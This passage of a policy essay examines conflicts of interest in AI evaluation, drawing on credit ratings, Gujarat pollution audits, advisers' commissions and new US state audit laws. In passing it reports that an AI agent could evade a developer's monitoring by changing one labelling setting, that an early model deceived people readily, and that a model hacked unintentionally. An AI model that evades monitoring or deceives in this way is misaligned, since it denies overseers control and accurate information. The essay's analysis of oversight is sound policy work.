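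Congress relied heavily on disclosure in 2006, when it required credit rating agencies to register and disclose their conflicts of interest, even though investors already knew that issuers paid for the ratings. Under the Securities and Exchange Commission's rules, an agency may accept payment from an issuer if it discloses and manages the conflict. In 2010 the Senate voted for a stronger measure, a board that would assign an agency to each new mortgage security or similar product. In the final law, Congress told the commission to study the idea first. The commission published its study in 2012 but never set up the system, and issuers still pay for most ratings.

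This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosing an evaluator's fee will lead the developer to stop paying it. Many investors couldn't easily ignore a conflicted rating, because regulations and their own investment rules referred to ratings by name. The fourth premise, that recipients have a better option, did not hold for these investors, even though they knew about the conflict.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

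The best evidence that the terms on which auditors are hired affect their audits comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. From 1996, its most polluting plants needed an annual audit by an outside firm, which measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers changed several things at once:

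- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid every auditor a fixed fee from a common pool.
- They sent a second team to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards.
- In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in smoke. When the researchers measured the emissions themselves, they found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that some were invented.

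Auditors working under the new terms were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the difference came from the terms, not from better auditors. In response, the plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

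The plants cut their emissions because the regulator received the auditors' reports and could punish the plants or even close them. If the auditors had reported truthfully to a regulator that did nothing, emissions might not have changed.

We can't tell from the experiment how much each change contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the second measurements, or the second measurements might have been enough alone. Repeating the measurements also suited this problem because a second team could put a probe into the same chimney. An AI regulator could check a model's refusal rate in much the same way, but not a judgement about acceptable risk.

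### How AI evaluators get money and access

Kalkar and colleagues write that developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what becomes public. The main evaluators differ in which of these decisions they have removed from the developer's control.

METR, the non-profit that examined Anthropic's monitoring systems, relies on donations and says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and credits for running them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, has relied on both grants and contracts with developers. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded. But they too have tested unreleased models mainly under voluntary agreements, so a developer could in principle refuse them access to the next one.

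Government institutes are also unequal, even though they are publicly funded. Adan and colleagues examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten institutes and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute designed new tasks on fraud and phishing for one exercise, but there is no record that it ran a model. An institute that doesn't run the models contributes to a test without being able to check the result.

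Developers publish more about what evaluators found than about the terms they worked under. In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version because it deceived people so readily. Anthropic said it had since largely fixed the problem. A published finding this harsh is better evidence of an evaluator's independence than a sentence about fees would be, though readers can't know whether other findings stayed private.

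Evaluators have sometimes disclosed the terms of their work themselves. When METR published its assessment of GPT-5 in August 2025, it noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to approve the text, and that this wasn't true of METR's other published reports. Readers can't tell from this what, if anything, OpenAI changed, but they can reasonably give more weight to METR's criticisms of GPT-5 than to its reassurances, since the criticisms remained after a review that would tend to remove them.

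Access also includes how much time an evaluator gets with a model. METR had about three weeks with OpenAI's o3 before the model's release in April 2025. If an evaluator needs one week to set up its tests and another to write its report, a developer that gives it three weeks instead of six cuts its testing time from four weeks to one.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluating organizations, has published a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent assessments. As Adan and colleagues summarize it, evaluators need at least the freedom to ask a model open-ended questions, and ideally access to its inner workings. They also need enough computing power and time to explore what they find, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the results. Kalkar and colleagues add that, under the standard, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own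 shares in it.

These conditions cover access and publication well, but an evaluator could meet all of them even if the developer chose and paid it. The standard also assumes that the developer has already let the evaluator in. Adan and colleagues point out that whether an evaluator can obtain adequate access on its own terms is a separate question. A developer could meet the standard with every evaluator it invites without ever inviting its sternest critics.

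### FrontierMath and a disclosure that came late

In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research organization, introduced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of them secret so that developers couldn't train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Epoch did not disclose until around then that OpenAI had supported the project.

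The details came out in January 2025, after a contractor complained publicly that many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, but Epoch held back a set for checking. OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train on the ones it had. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have bargained harder for the right to tell contributors.

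Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The public version of o3 scored about 10 per cent when Epoch tested it in April, but OpenAI had tested a different version in December, and the two tests also used different sets of problems and probably different amounts of computing power.

The late disclosure did harm even if OpenAI kept its word. The mathematicians lost the chance to turn down work that an AI developer was paying for, and people who read about the 25 per cent in December couldn't ask how the company had handled the answers. Epoch also seems to have wanted to disclose earlier than its contract allowed. A law requiring evaluators to disclose their funding would have helped it negotiate for that, because OpenAI couldn't have asked it to sign away a legal duty.

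### Evaluators who work inside the company

Most outside evaluators have tested models remotely, so they couldn't see how a developer uses its models internally. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that this access lets them examine systems too sensitive to share remotely and follow up on unexpected findings.

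METR's three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 show what such access can reveal. Anthropic monitored only activity that its systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, its programming tool. An AI agent could avoid monitoring completely by changing one setting that gave its activity a different label. METR said some of the weaknesses it found would have been "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

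After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The incident also produced so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators continuously, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-like access as well. Charnock and colleagues compare the practice with on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production. But American inspectors in those industries work for the government and have a legal right to enter, whereas embedded evaluators at an AI company need its invitation. Because the company can withdraw that invitation, it still controls who evaluates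 it and what access they get, even if it shows them a great deal.

Working beside a company's staff for months may also make an evaluator less willing to embarrass them. Kalkar and colleagues cite research that found considerable "cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees, who often share social networks and ways of thinking about risk. This problem also applies to remote evaluators, but sharing an office probably makes it worse.

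Kalkar and colleagues reported in the autumn that tensions over publishing findings were already threatening the independence of the new arrangements. Anthropic had publicly proposed generous terms in June, when it called for a law requiring independent evaluators. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes those terms. Evaluators would have no financial interest in the developer and would see its unredacted risk report. They would publish a review stating whether they disagreed with the report's main claims, and could criticize how the developer had behaved during the review. They would have to keep confidential information secret, including a model's architecture, cost and size.

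A developer and an evaluator could easily disagree about what that last exception covers. If an evaluator found that agents could escape monitoring by changing a particular setting, the developer might fairly object to naming the setting, but not to reporting that the monitoring had failed. Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control, publish a detailed report at least every three months and tell readers whether the redactions mattered to its conclusions.

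Anthropic has also worked with the consulting firm Accenture to create an evaluation practice. Accenture already earns money by helping clients adopt Anthropic's models. If the practice evaluated those models, Accenture would have a commercial reason to want them to do well, even if the practice charged Anthropic nothing.

### What the new laws require of evaluators

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires them, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. California passed two laws about evaluators in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 lets the state designate qualified auditors as independent verification organizations. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and will prohibit anyone not on it from conducting certain audits.

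| | Illinois's SB 315 | California's SB 813 | California's AB 1405 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act | Large developers need an audit every year from 2028 | The state must set criteria for designation by 2028 | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Selection | The developer chooses | Clients choose, if they want a review at all | Clients choose |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not by result | The client may pay market rates, but not by result | The client may pay reasonable compensation |
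| Access | Everything reasonably necessary, under the developer's security rules | The law sets no minimum | The auditor must report gaps in its access |
| Publication | The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days | The organization reports yearly on its methods, not its findings | The auditor gives its report to the client |
| Future jobs | No specific rule | No specific rule | No job talks during the audit |

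Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) prohibits a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The audit report must name the people who worked on it and state any conflicts of interest they have, which goes further than any state's rules on transparency reports. However, the law doesn't list the auditor's fee among the report's required contents. Since the law expressly allows the developer to pay the auditor, an auditor could plausibly decide that an ordinary fee isn't a conflict it has to disclose.

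The audit is also narrower than many readers will assume. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with its legal duties, including the duty to follow its own framework, and on the developer's internal controls. If the framework promises only "appropriate testing", an honest auditor might find compliance without judging whether the model was safe.

Regulators may not see the full report either. The developer sends a redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and when they ask for access, the law again provides for a redacted version. If an auditor's criticism depends on a trade secret, the officials who could act on it may therefore not see the most important part.

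Under California's SB 813, designated organizations must be free from a client's control, and the state can withdraw the designation of any whose conflicts of interest impair their independence. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), each year they must tell the state about any funding change relevant to their independence. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit that met one of the standards the state identifies counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. That gives a developer some reason to pay for a review voluntarily, but also a reason to choose a reviewer likely to be lenient.

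An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to write safety standards, but legislators removed that provision in August. BSA, a trade group for software companies, welcomed the change but still called a California framework for these organizations premature. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill and has published a survey in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea. That result deserves some of the caution readers would apply to a developer's own risk rating.

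AB 1405 has the most detailed rules about individual auditors. They can't audit their own work, and anyone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may therefore apply to the client soon after finishing a favourable report. The bill bans job talks during the audit, but that doesn't help much if she already knows that she wants to work there.

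These rules also cover only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so they might well not cover a test of whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

### Paying evaluators from a common fund

All three laws let the company under review choose its evaluator, a practice the Gujarat experiment changed. Kalkar and colleagues propose a system much closer to the one in that experiment. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a common fund. A public or non-profit body would decide which evaluators were qualified, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block.

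Several of the paper's authors work for organizations that evaluate AI, so they might gain from a law that guaranteed such organizations an income. The paper's proposal also rests on precedents that are weaker than the Gujarat evidence. In the United States, public companies pay compulsory fees to support the board that oversees their auditors, but each company still pays its own auditor. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, which is closer to the proposal, although the reviewers are public employees. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the board that reviews its decisions about users' posts, and the board still depends on Meta to add money to the trust.

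A common fund would deal with how evaluators are selected and paid, but a developer could still slow an evaluator down by withholding documents. Kalkar and colleagues would let a neutral authority settle disputes over access and allow evaluators to publish a finding of "insufficient evidence". By the logic of unravelling, a developer with good results would then have a reason to share its documents if readers and regulators treated that finding as bad news.

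Critics rightly object that such a system could lose expertise. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the developers or for the evaluators that developers hire. A strict ban on former employees would make the evaluators more independent but exclude some people who know where to look for problems. Random assignment could also waste knowledge. If an evaluator spends two months learning how one company's monitoring works and then moves to another company, its successor has to start again. A public body could reduce this loss by assigning each evaluator for several years, but that would give the evaluator more time to grow friendly with the company's staff.

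Security is a more serious objection to random assignment at AI companies than it was in Gujarat, where an indiscreet auditor might have revealed how a factory made its dye. A careless evaluator at an AI company could leak a way to break a model's safeguards, or the model itself. Developers therefore have a legitimate interest in who evaluates their models, but they could protect it without choosing the evaluators themselves. They could object to particular evaluators for stated reasons, which an outside body would judge, and require evaluators to work on company machines.

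The cost looks manageable for the largest companies. If a year's review took 12 specialists at $500,000 each, including their computing costs, it would cost $6 million. A developer with annual revenue of $47 billion brings that in in about 67 minutes. The same review would cost 1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer with $600 million, just above the threshold in the state laws, so the fund would probably need to charge according to size. A delay of several weeks while evaluators finished could cost a large developer much more than the fee.

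Disclosure is cheaper and needs no new institution. It should also work better on evaluators than on developers, because readers may not already know about an evaluator's conflict, and the evaluator can often give it up. An evaluator that had to publish its fee, its other business with the developer and the developer's right to edit its report might refuse the other business and the editing right. But it can't easily refuse the fee without another source of income, and the history of credit ratings suggests that readers will get used to a conflict that every evaluator discloses.

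A state unwilling to stop developers choosing their evaluators could still have some evaluations repeated, as Gujarat did with its measurements. Suppose a public body repeats one evaluation in five, catches a slanted one half the time and then ends the evaluator's licence. The evaluator in the earlier example, which gained $1 million on average by going easy on its client, would face a 10 per cent chance of losing its business. If it had only that client, it would stand to lose $2.5 million, and the expected penalty of $250,000 wouldn't deter it. With ten such clients it would stand to lose $25 million, and the expected penalty would rise to $2.5 million. These checks therefore work best on evaluators that don't depend on a single developer. They would also work better on test results than on judgements about acceptable risk. If a repeat evaluation could expose a slanted judgement only one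 time in ten, the expected penalty even for the evaluator with ten clients would be $500,000, less than the $1 million it gained.

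## Remedies other than disclosure

A law can deal with a conflict of interest without relying on anyone to read a report. It can ban the payment that creates the conflict, require the conflicted person to serve someone else's interests, or require inspections. A ban on commissions protects even a client who never reads a disclosure form. But somebody has to enforce the ban, and it may remove something useful along with the conflict.

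| What the law changes | In older markets | For a frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The interest | Banning or capping commissions | Keeping the people who approve a release out of commercial roles |
| The conduct | A duty to serve the client | Liability for harm, or release only after an outside finding |
| The flow of information | Inspection, protection for whistleblowers | The same |

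### Britain's ban on commissions

Until the end of 2012, companies that sold investment products in the UK could pay commission to the advisers who recommended them. The regulator then banned these payments, so clients had to pay advisers themselves. The Financial Conduct Authority, which now regulates the market, hired the consultancy Europe Economics to review the results. The consultancy's *Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for products that had paid little or nothing.

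The ban applied to the whole country, so Europe Economics had no similar group of unaffected advisers for comparison. Its best evidence is that the shift between products was abrupt and came around the date of the ban, whereas the growth of online investment platforms could explain only a gradual shift. But advisers had to obtain better qualifications at the same time, which might have improved their recommendations.

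The FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) reported that clients still had a limited understanding of what advisers charged, although firms had become better at disclosing it. So advice became less biased even though the second premise, that recipients understand what they are told, was still largely false. The finding about clients' understanding was unflattering to the FCA, which had an interest in a good result because its predecessor had introduced the ban.

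Europe Economics couldn't tell whether clients' total costs had gone up or down. Product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advice became more expensive. If a fund's annual charge fell from 1.5 to 1 per cent, a client with £50,000 in it would save £250 a year, and an adviser's fee of £250 would cancel that out.

Critics had also warned that people with modest savings would lose access to advice. Europe Economics identified three groups of people who might need advice but not get it: those who weren't looking for it, those who wouldn't pay what it cost, and those whom advisers turned away. The ban had probably enlarged the second group by revealing the price. The third group was probably small, because although some firms had begun to focus on wealthier clients, most advisers still had room for new clients.

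The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) reports that 4.1 million adults had taken financial advice in the previous year, up from 3.1 million in 2017. The average advised customer had more than £150,000 under advice. Of people with at least £10,000 to invest, 54 per cent had received no formal support, though many people without advice said they didn't need it. We can't infer the ban's effect from these figures, because the earliest is from 2017, more than four years after the ban took effect.

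The ban left one conflict in place. According to Europe Economics, most firms chose to charge only clients who went ahead with an investment. An adviser paid this way no longer cares which fund his client buys, but he still gains if she invests her savings when she would do better to pay off a debt. An AI developer's interest in releasing its model resembles the adviser's interest in making a sale.

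### Cutting commissions without banning them

Israel provides a better comparison than Britain. In 2013 its government reduced commissions on mutual funds by different amounts for different types of fund. *Regulating Commission-Based Financial Advice* (2022) uses these differences to estimate the effects. It reports that the funds' annual expenses fell by a large amount and that investors then put more money into them. Funds whose investors were sensitive to price had 35 per cent larger inflows.

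There is also a theoretical argument for capping commissions rather than banning them. *Capping Commissions in the Presence of Price Competition* (Schuler, 2020) models two competing sellers and finds that a small commission can lead to lower prices than no commission. An adviser who is paid only when the client buys will hesitate to recommend an overpriced product, because the client may then buy nothing. This gives sellers more reason to keep prices down. But Schuler assumes that clients don't suspect the adviser's motives, and his result is clearest when the sellers have the same costs.

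### Why a ban can help naive clients and hurt wary ones

Whether a ban helps depends partly on what clients already believe. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) compares naive clients, who think advisers are unbiased, with wary clients, who understand advisers' incentives.

Suppose a client is choosing between a basic fund and a premium fund, and the right one is worth $1,000 more to her than the wrong one. Only the adviser can judge which is right, and his estimate of the chance that the premium fund is right is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. An unbiased adviser would recommend the premium fund whenever that chance was above 50 per cent. Clients who followed that recommendation would be $500 better off on average than with the basic fund, before any difference in price. A naive client, who assumes her adviser is unbiased, will therefore pay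 up to $500 more for the premium fund.

The seller can charge her the $500 and pay it to the adviser as a commission, recovering its share of the profit through a fixed payment from him. If recommending the wrong fund costs the adviser $1,000 in lost business or a bad conscience, he now recommends the premium fund whenever its chance of being right is above 25 per cent. On average, the client ends up $187.50 worse off than if she had bought the basic fund without advice. If the law bans commissions, the adviser has no reason to steer her toward the premium fund. He charges her $250, which is what unbiased advice is worth to her, so she ends up as well off as she would have been without advice.

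Disclosure would work as well as a ban here if it made the client wary. Inderst and Ottaviani noted in the 2009 version of *How (not) to Pay for Advice* that a general warning would be enough, without details of the commission. But sellers have little reason to give that warning themselves, because they earn more from naive clients, even when they face competition. Naivety seems common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of about 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought financial products, more than half of whom thought that advisers or a provider's own staff gave completely independent advice.

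A ban can make advice worse for wary clients by giving the adviser less reason to find out what suits them. Suppose a specialized insurance policy suits one client in ten and a standard one suits the rest. Finding out which policy suits a client would take $25 of the adviser's time, and recommending the wrong one would cost him $200.

Without a commission, he can recommend the standard policy to everyone and be wrong one time in ten. Research would save him only $20 on average, so he doesn't do it. If the specialized policy pays him a $100 commission, research is worth $30 to him, because one time in ten it avoids a $200 loss and earns him $100, so he does it. If the right policy is worth $1,000 more to the client, she gains $100 on average, far more than the average commission of $10. A flat fee wouldn't have the same effect, because he would receive it whether or not he did the research.

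A commission of $250 would be too high, because the adviser would then recommend the specialized policy to everyone without checking. In Inderst and Ottaviani's fuller model, research leaves some doubt, so even a useful commission biases the advice a little. This small bias does almost no harm because it changes only the closest decisions, while the extra research the commission encourages improves many others.

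### What a duty to serve the client achieved

A law can also leave the commission in place and require the adviser to put the client first. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, studied American sales of variable annuities, retirement products that combine investments with insurance. Insurers typically paid brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities. Sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

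In 2016 the US Department of Labor proposed to hold brokers to a fiduciary standard, a legal duty to act in the client's interest. Sales of high-expense annuities then fell by 52 per cent, before any court had enforced the duty, and annuity sales became more sensitive to expenses. How much investors gained is less clear, because a client who stops buying an expensive annuity may buy a cheaper one or nothing at all. The change in conduct also depended on the rule staying in force, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018.

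Neither remedy applies directly to frontier developers. Nobody can ban a company's interest in selling its own product without banning the sale, and a fiduciary duty needs a client, but most of the people at risk from a model are not the developer's clients. The nearest equivalents are making the developer pay for the harm, taking the release decision away from it, or giving that decision to people inside the company who gain less from a release.

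### Making developers pay for harm

Liability can make a developer account for harm to people who aren't its customers. Suppose a month's work on a safeguard would cost a developer $200 million in lost sales and remove a one-in-1,000 chance of a $300 billion disaster. The expected harm is $300 million, so the work is worth doing. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would do it, even if its customers had never heard of the risk.

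In practice the company would probably expect to pay for much less. If victims could prove their case only half the time, the expected bill would be $150 million, and releasing the model early would be cheaper. The same would be true if the whole company were worth only $100 billion, because it couldn't pay more than it had. Proof would often be difficult, because a court would have to decide whether an attacker could have managed without the model and whether a better safeguard would have stopped him.

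Lawmakers could make developers buy insurance to fill part of this gap. An insurer has some of the expertise of a paid evaluator but a different incentive, since it loses money if it underestimates a model's danger. But insurers would be unlikely to cover a $300 billion loss, so they would be more useful for accidents on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in.

Courts could also award extra damages in smaller cases to account for disasters that a company could never pay for. If one in 100 accidents of a certain kind would cause $1 trillion of harm beyond the company's means, the extra award in each smaller case would be about $10 billion. But nobody knows the true proportion, and a court that guessed one in 1,000 would award about $1 billion instead. Liability therefore works better for harms that have happened often enough for insurers and courts to estimate them.

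### Requiring an outside finding before release

Lawmakers could instead bar developers from releasing a model until an outside body finds its risk acceptable. This would prevent some disasters that courts could only punish afterward under liability law. It would also make the developer's bias matter much less.

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 models were dangerous and 900 were safe. A developer that leaned towards release would approve 60 of the dangerous models and 891 of the safe ones, while an impartial assessor would approve 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones. Giving the decision to the assessor would therefore stop 40 more dangerous models and hold up 36 more safe ones. If each of those 36 delays cost $200 million, the total would be $7.2 billion. The rule would be worth that cost if the 40 dangerous models it stopped would have caused more than $180 million of harm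 each, on average.

The result changes if the review takes time. A week's delay for all 1,000 models, at $50 million each, would add $50 billion to the cost. The rule would then be justified only if a dangerous model caused more than $1.4 billion of harm on average. Reviewers could reduce the delay by starting during training, as embedded evaluators could do. They would have to start early anyway to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing.

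A regulator might also lack the expertise to decide. Bommasani and colleagues write that AI does not yet have a rigorous science of evaluation, so official approval could reassure people more than it should. Understaffed regulators may also delegate the work to the industry. The US Federal Aviation Administration relied on Boeing employees for much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

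But a regulator doesn't need perfect tests to improve on a conflicted developer. The impartial assessor in the example may have run the same tests as the developer and judged the results differently. A regulator's lack of expertise is a good reason to pay specialists properly and let it use outside evaluators, but not to leave the decision with the company that profits from it.

A body with the power to block any release could favour a company with political friends or demand concessions unrelated to safety. It would also have an interest of its own in withholding approval, since officials are likely to be blamed for approving a model that causes a disaster, but few people will notice if they delay a useful one.

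Lawmakers could limit this power by dividing it. An evaluator would report what a model can do, the regulator would apply published criteria to that finding within a fixed time, and the developer could appeal to a court. Without such a rule, the power to decide stays with the few companies that train these models, which don't have to give reasons that a court can review.

### Separating the release decision from sales

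Changing the bonuses and shareholdings of the people who approve a release would reduce their conflict of interest. But they would also need to have no commercial role, have the power to stop a release, and be protected from dismissal if they used it.

That protection may be hard to provide. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the company's staff, many of whom had a financial stake in it, threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The episode showed that a board can have the legal power to make an unwelcome decision and still be unable to enforce it, although this dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model.

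A release committee might be in a stronger position, because postponing one model threatens employees' wealth much less than removing the chief executive would. A law could help by requiring the company to tell a regulator whenever it overruled the committee or dismissed a member. Even then, the company could still appoint people inclined to agree with it.

Inderst and Ottaviani's result about wary clients points to another difficulty. A risk assessor on a flat salary has no financial incentive to approve a model, but also none to spend another week looking for dangers. The developer could pay her a bonus for each serious weakness she finds and others confirm. She might then exaggerate small problems, but colleagues could check a reported weakness more easily than a claim that none existed.

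### Protecting whistleblowers and sending inspectors

Bommasani and colleagues argue that whistleblowers, if protected, can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. They also recommend safe harbours, which would protect outside evaluators from legal retaliation for testing models. Both remedies bring out information without the developer's cooperation.

SB 53 already forbids retaliation against certain employees, but protection from dismissal doesn't make up for a fall in the value of an employee's shares, though a reward might. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million for a violation, so a 30 per cent share would be $300,000. If an employee thought there was a one-in-ten chance of a penalty, her expected reward would be $30,000, less than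 the $100,000 the employee in the earlier example stood to lose on her shares.

Larger rewards for whistleblowers could tempt them to report weak cases or to wait while a violation grew. Developers also reasonably worry that an employee who sees only part of a project may misread it and reveal dangerous details. A confidential channel to a regulator addresses much of this concern if the regulator's staff can understand the complaint.

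The same staff could inspect developers without waiting for a complaint. Unlike embedded evaluators, inspectors with a legal right of entry wouldn't need an invitation. But like private auditors, they might hope to work for the companies they inspect. Requiring them to wait before taking such jobs would discourage some experts from becoming inspectors.

Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a system for reporting harms that occur after a model's release, because even a perfectly designed safety policy can't prevent all of them. Existing regulators could sometimes act on these reports without new powers over AI. A bank regulator, for instance, could intervene if a model gave a bank's customers false information.

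### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The document is one page long, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, and sets out four layers of oversight:

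1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

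According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the first layer also covers unintended hacking by models. It therefore addresses the kind of failure behind the Hugging Face break-in. The monitoring begins during training, whereas SB 53's public reports begin only at deployment. The board committee is a modest form of separation. It must ensure that the company fixes problems auditors find, but the reported terms don't give it a veto over a release.

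The accord doesn't change the developer's interest. It doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single method of testing, so each company can choose an auditor it likes. The companies will also meet regularly to set standards. They know the technology best, but they all gain from standards that are cheap to meet.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing". It creates no new legal duties, though it allows for its measures to become law later. A defender could argue that the companies agreed to it much faster than Congress could have passed a statute, and that it may make a later statute easier to write. This argument would be stronger if the accord set a date for the first audits or required the companies to publish them.

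On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to propose a definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days. Hindustan Times also reported that he had talked of creating a committee of about ten to oversee the sector. A definition could help determine which companies a later law covers, but it doesn't constrain any developer by itself.

### The records that other remedies need

None of these remedies needs customers to read anything, but each needs somebody to have a reliable record:

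| Remedy | What the record has to show | Who needs to see it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liability | What the developer knew about a danger, and when | Courts and the victims' lawyers |
| Outside finding before release | Every relevant test, including the unfavourable ones, and the version tested | The evaluator and the regulator |
| Separate release decision | Who approved the release, on what evidence, and what they stood to gain | The board and the regulator |
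| Inspection | How the company uses its models internally, and what has gone wrong | Inspectors |
| Whistleblower protection | What the company has told the public | Employees |

Only the last row requires a public document. For the others, a duty to keep records and hand them over would often be more useful than a duty to publish a summary. A court can't tell from the words "low risk" whether the developer ignored a warning, but it might from the test logs and the messages between testers and their managers.

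Liability can also reduce the evidence available to courts, because a company that expects a lawsuit may tell its staff to write less down or to discuss bad results only with its lawyers. Lawmakers could respond by listing the records that a developer must keep and letting courts assume the worst about any that are missing. The unravelling argument relies on sceptical customers making the same assumption about information a company withholds. The assumption should work better in court than in a market, because a judge would know which records the developer was supposed to have.

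A precise public promise helps whistleblowers more than a long one. An employee who saw testing stop after one week can report a specific violation if the framework promised three weeks. If the framework was vague, she has to persuade the regulator that one week wasn't enough.
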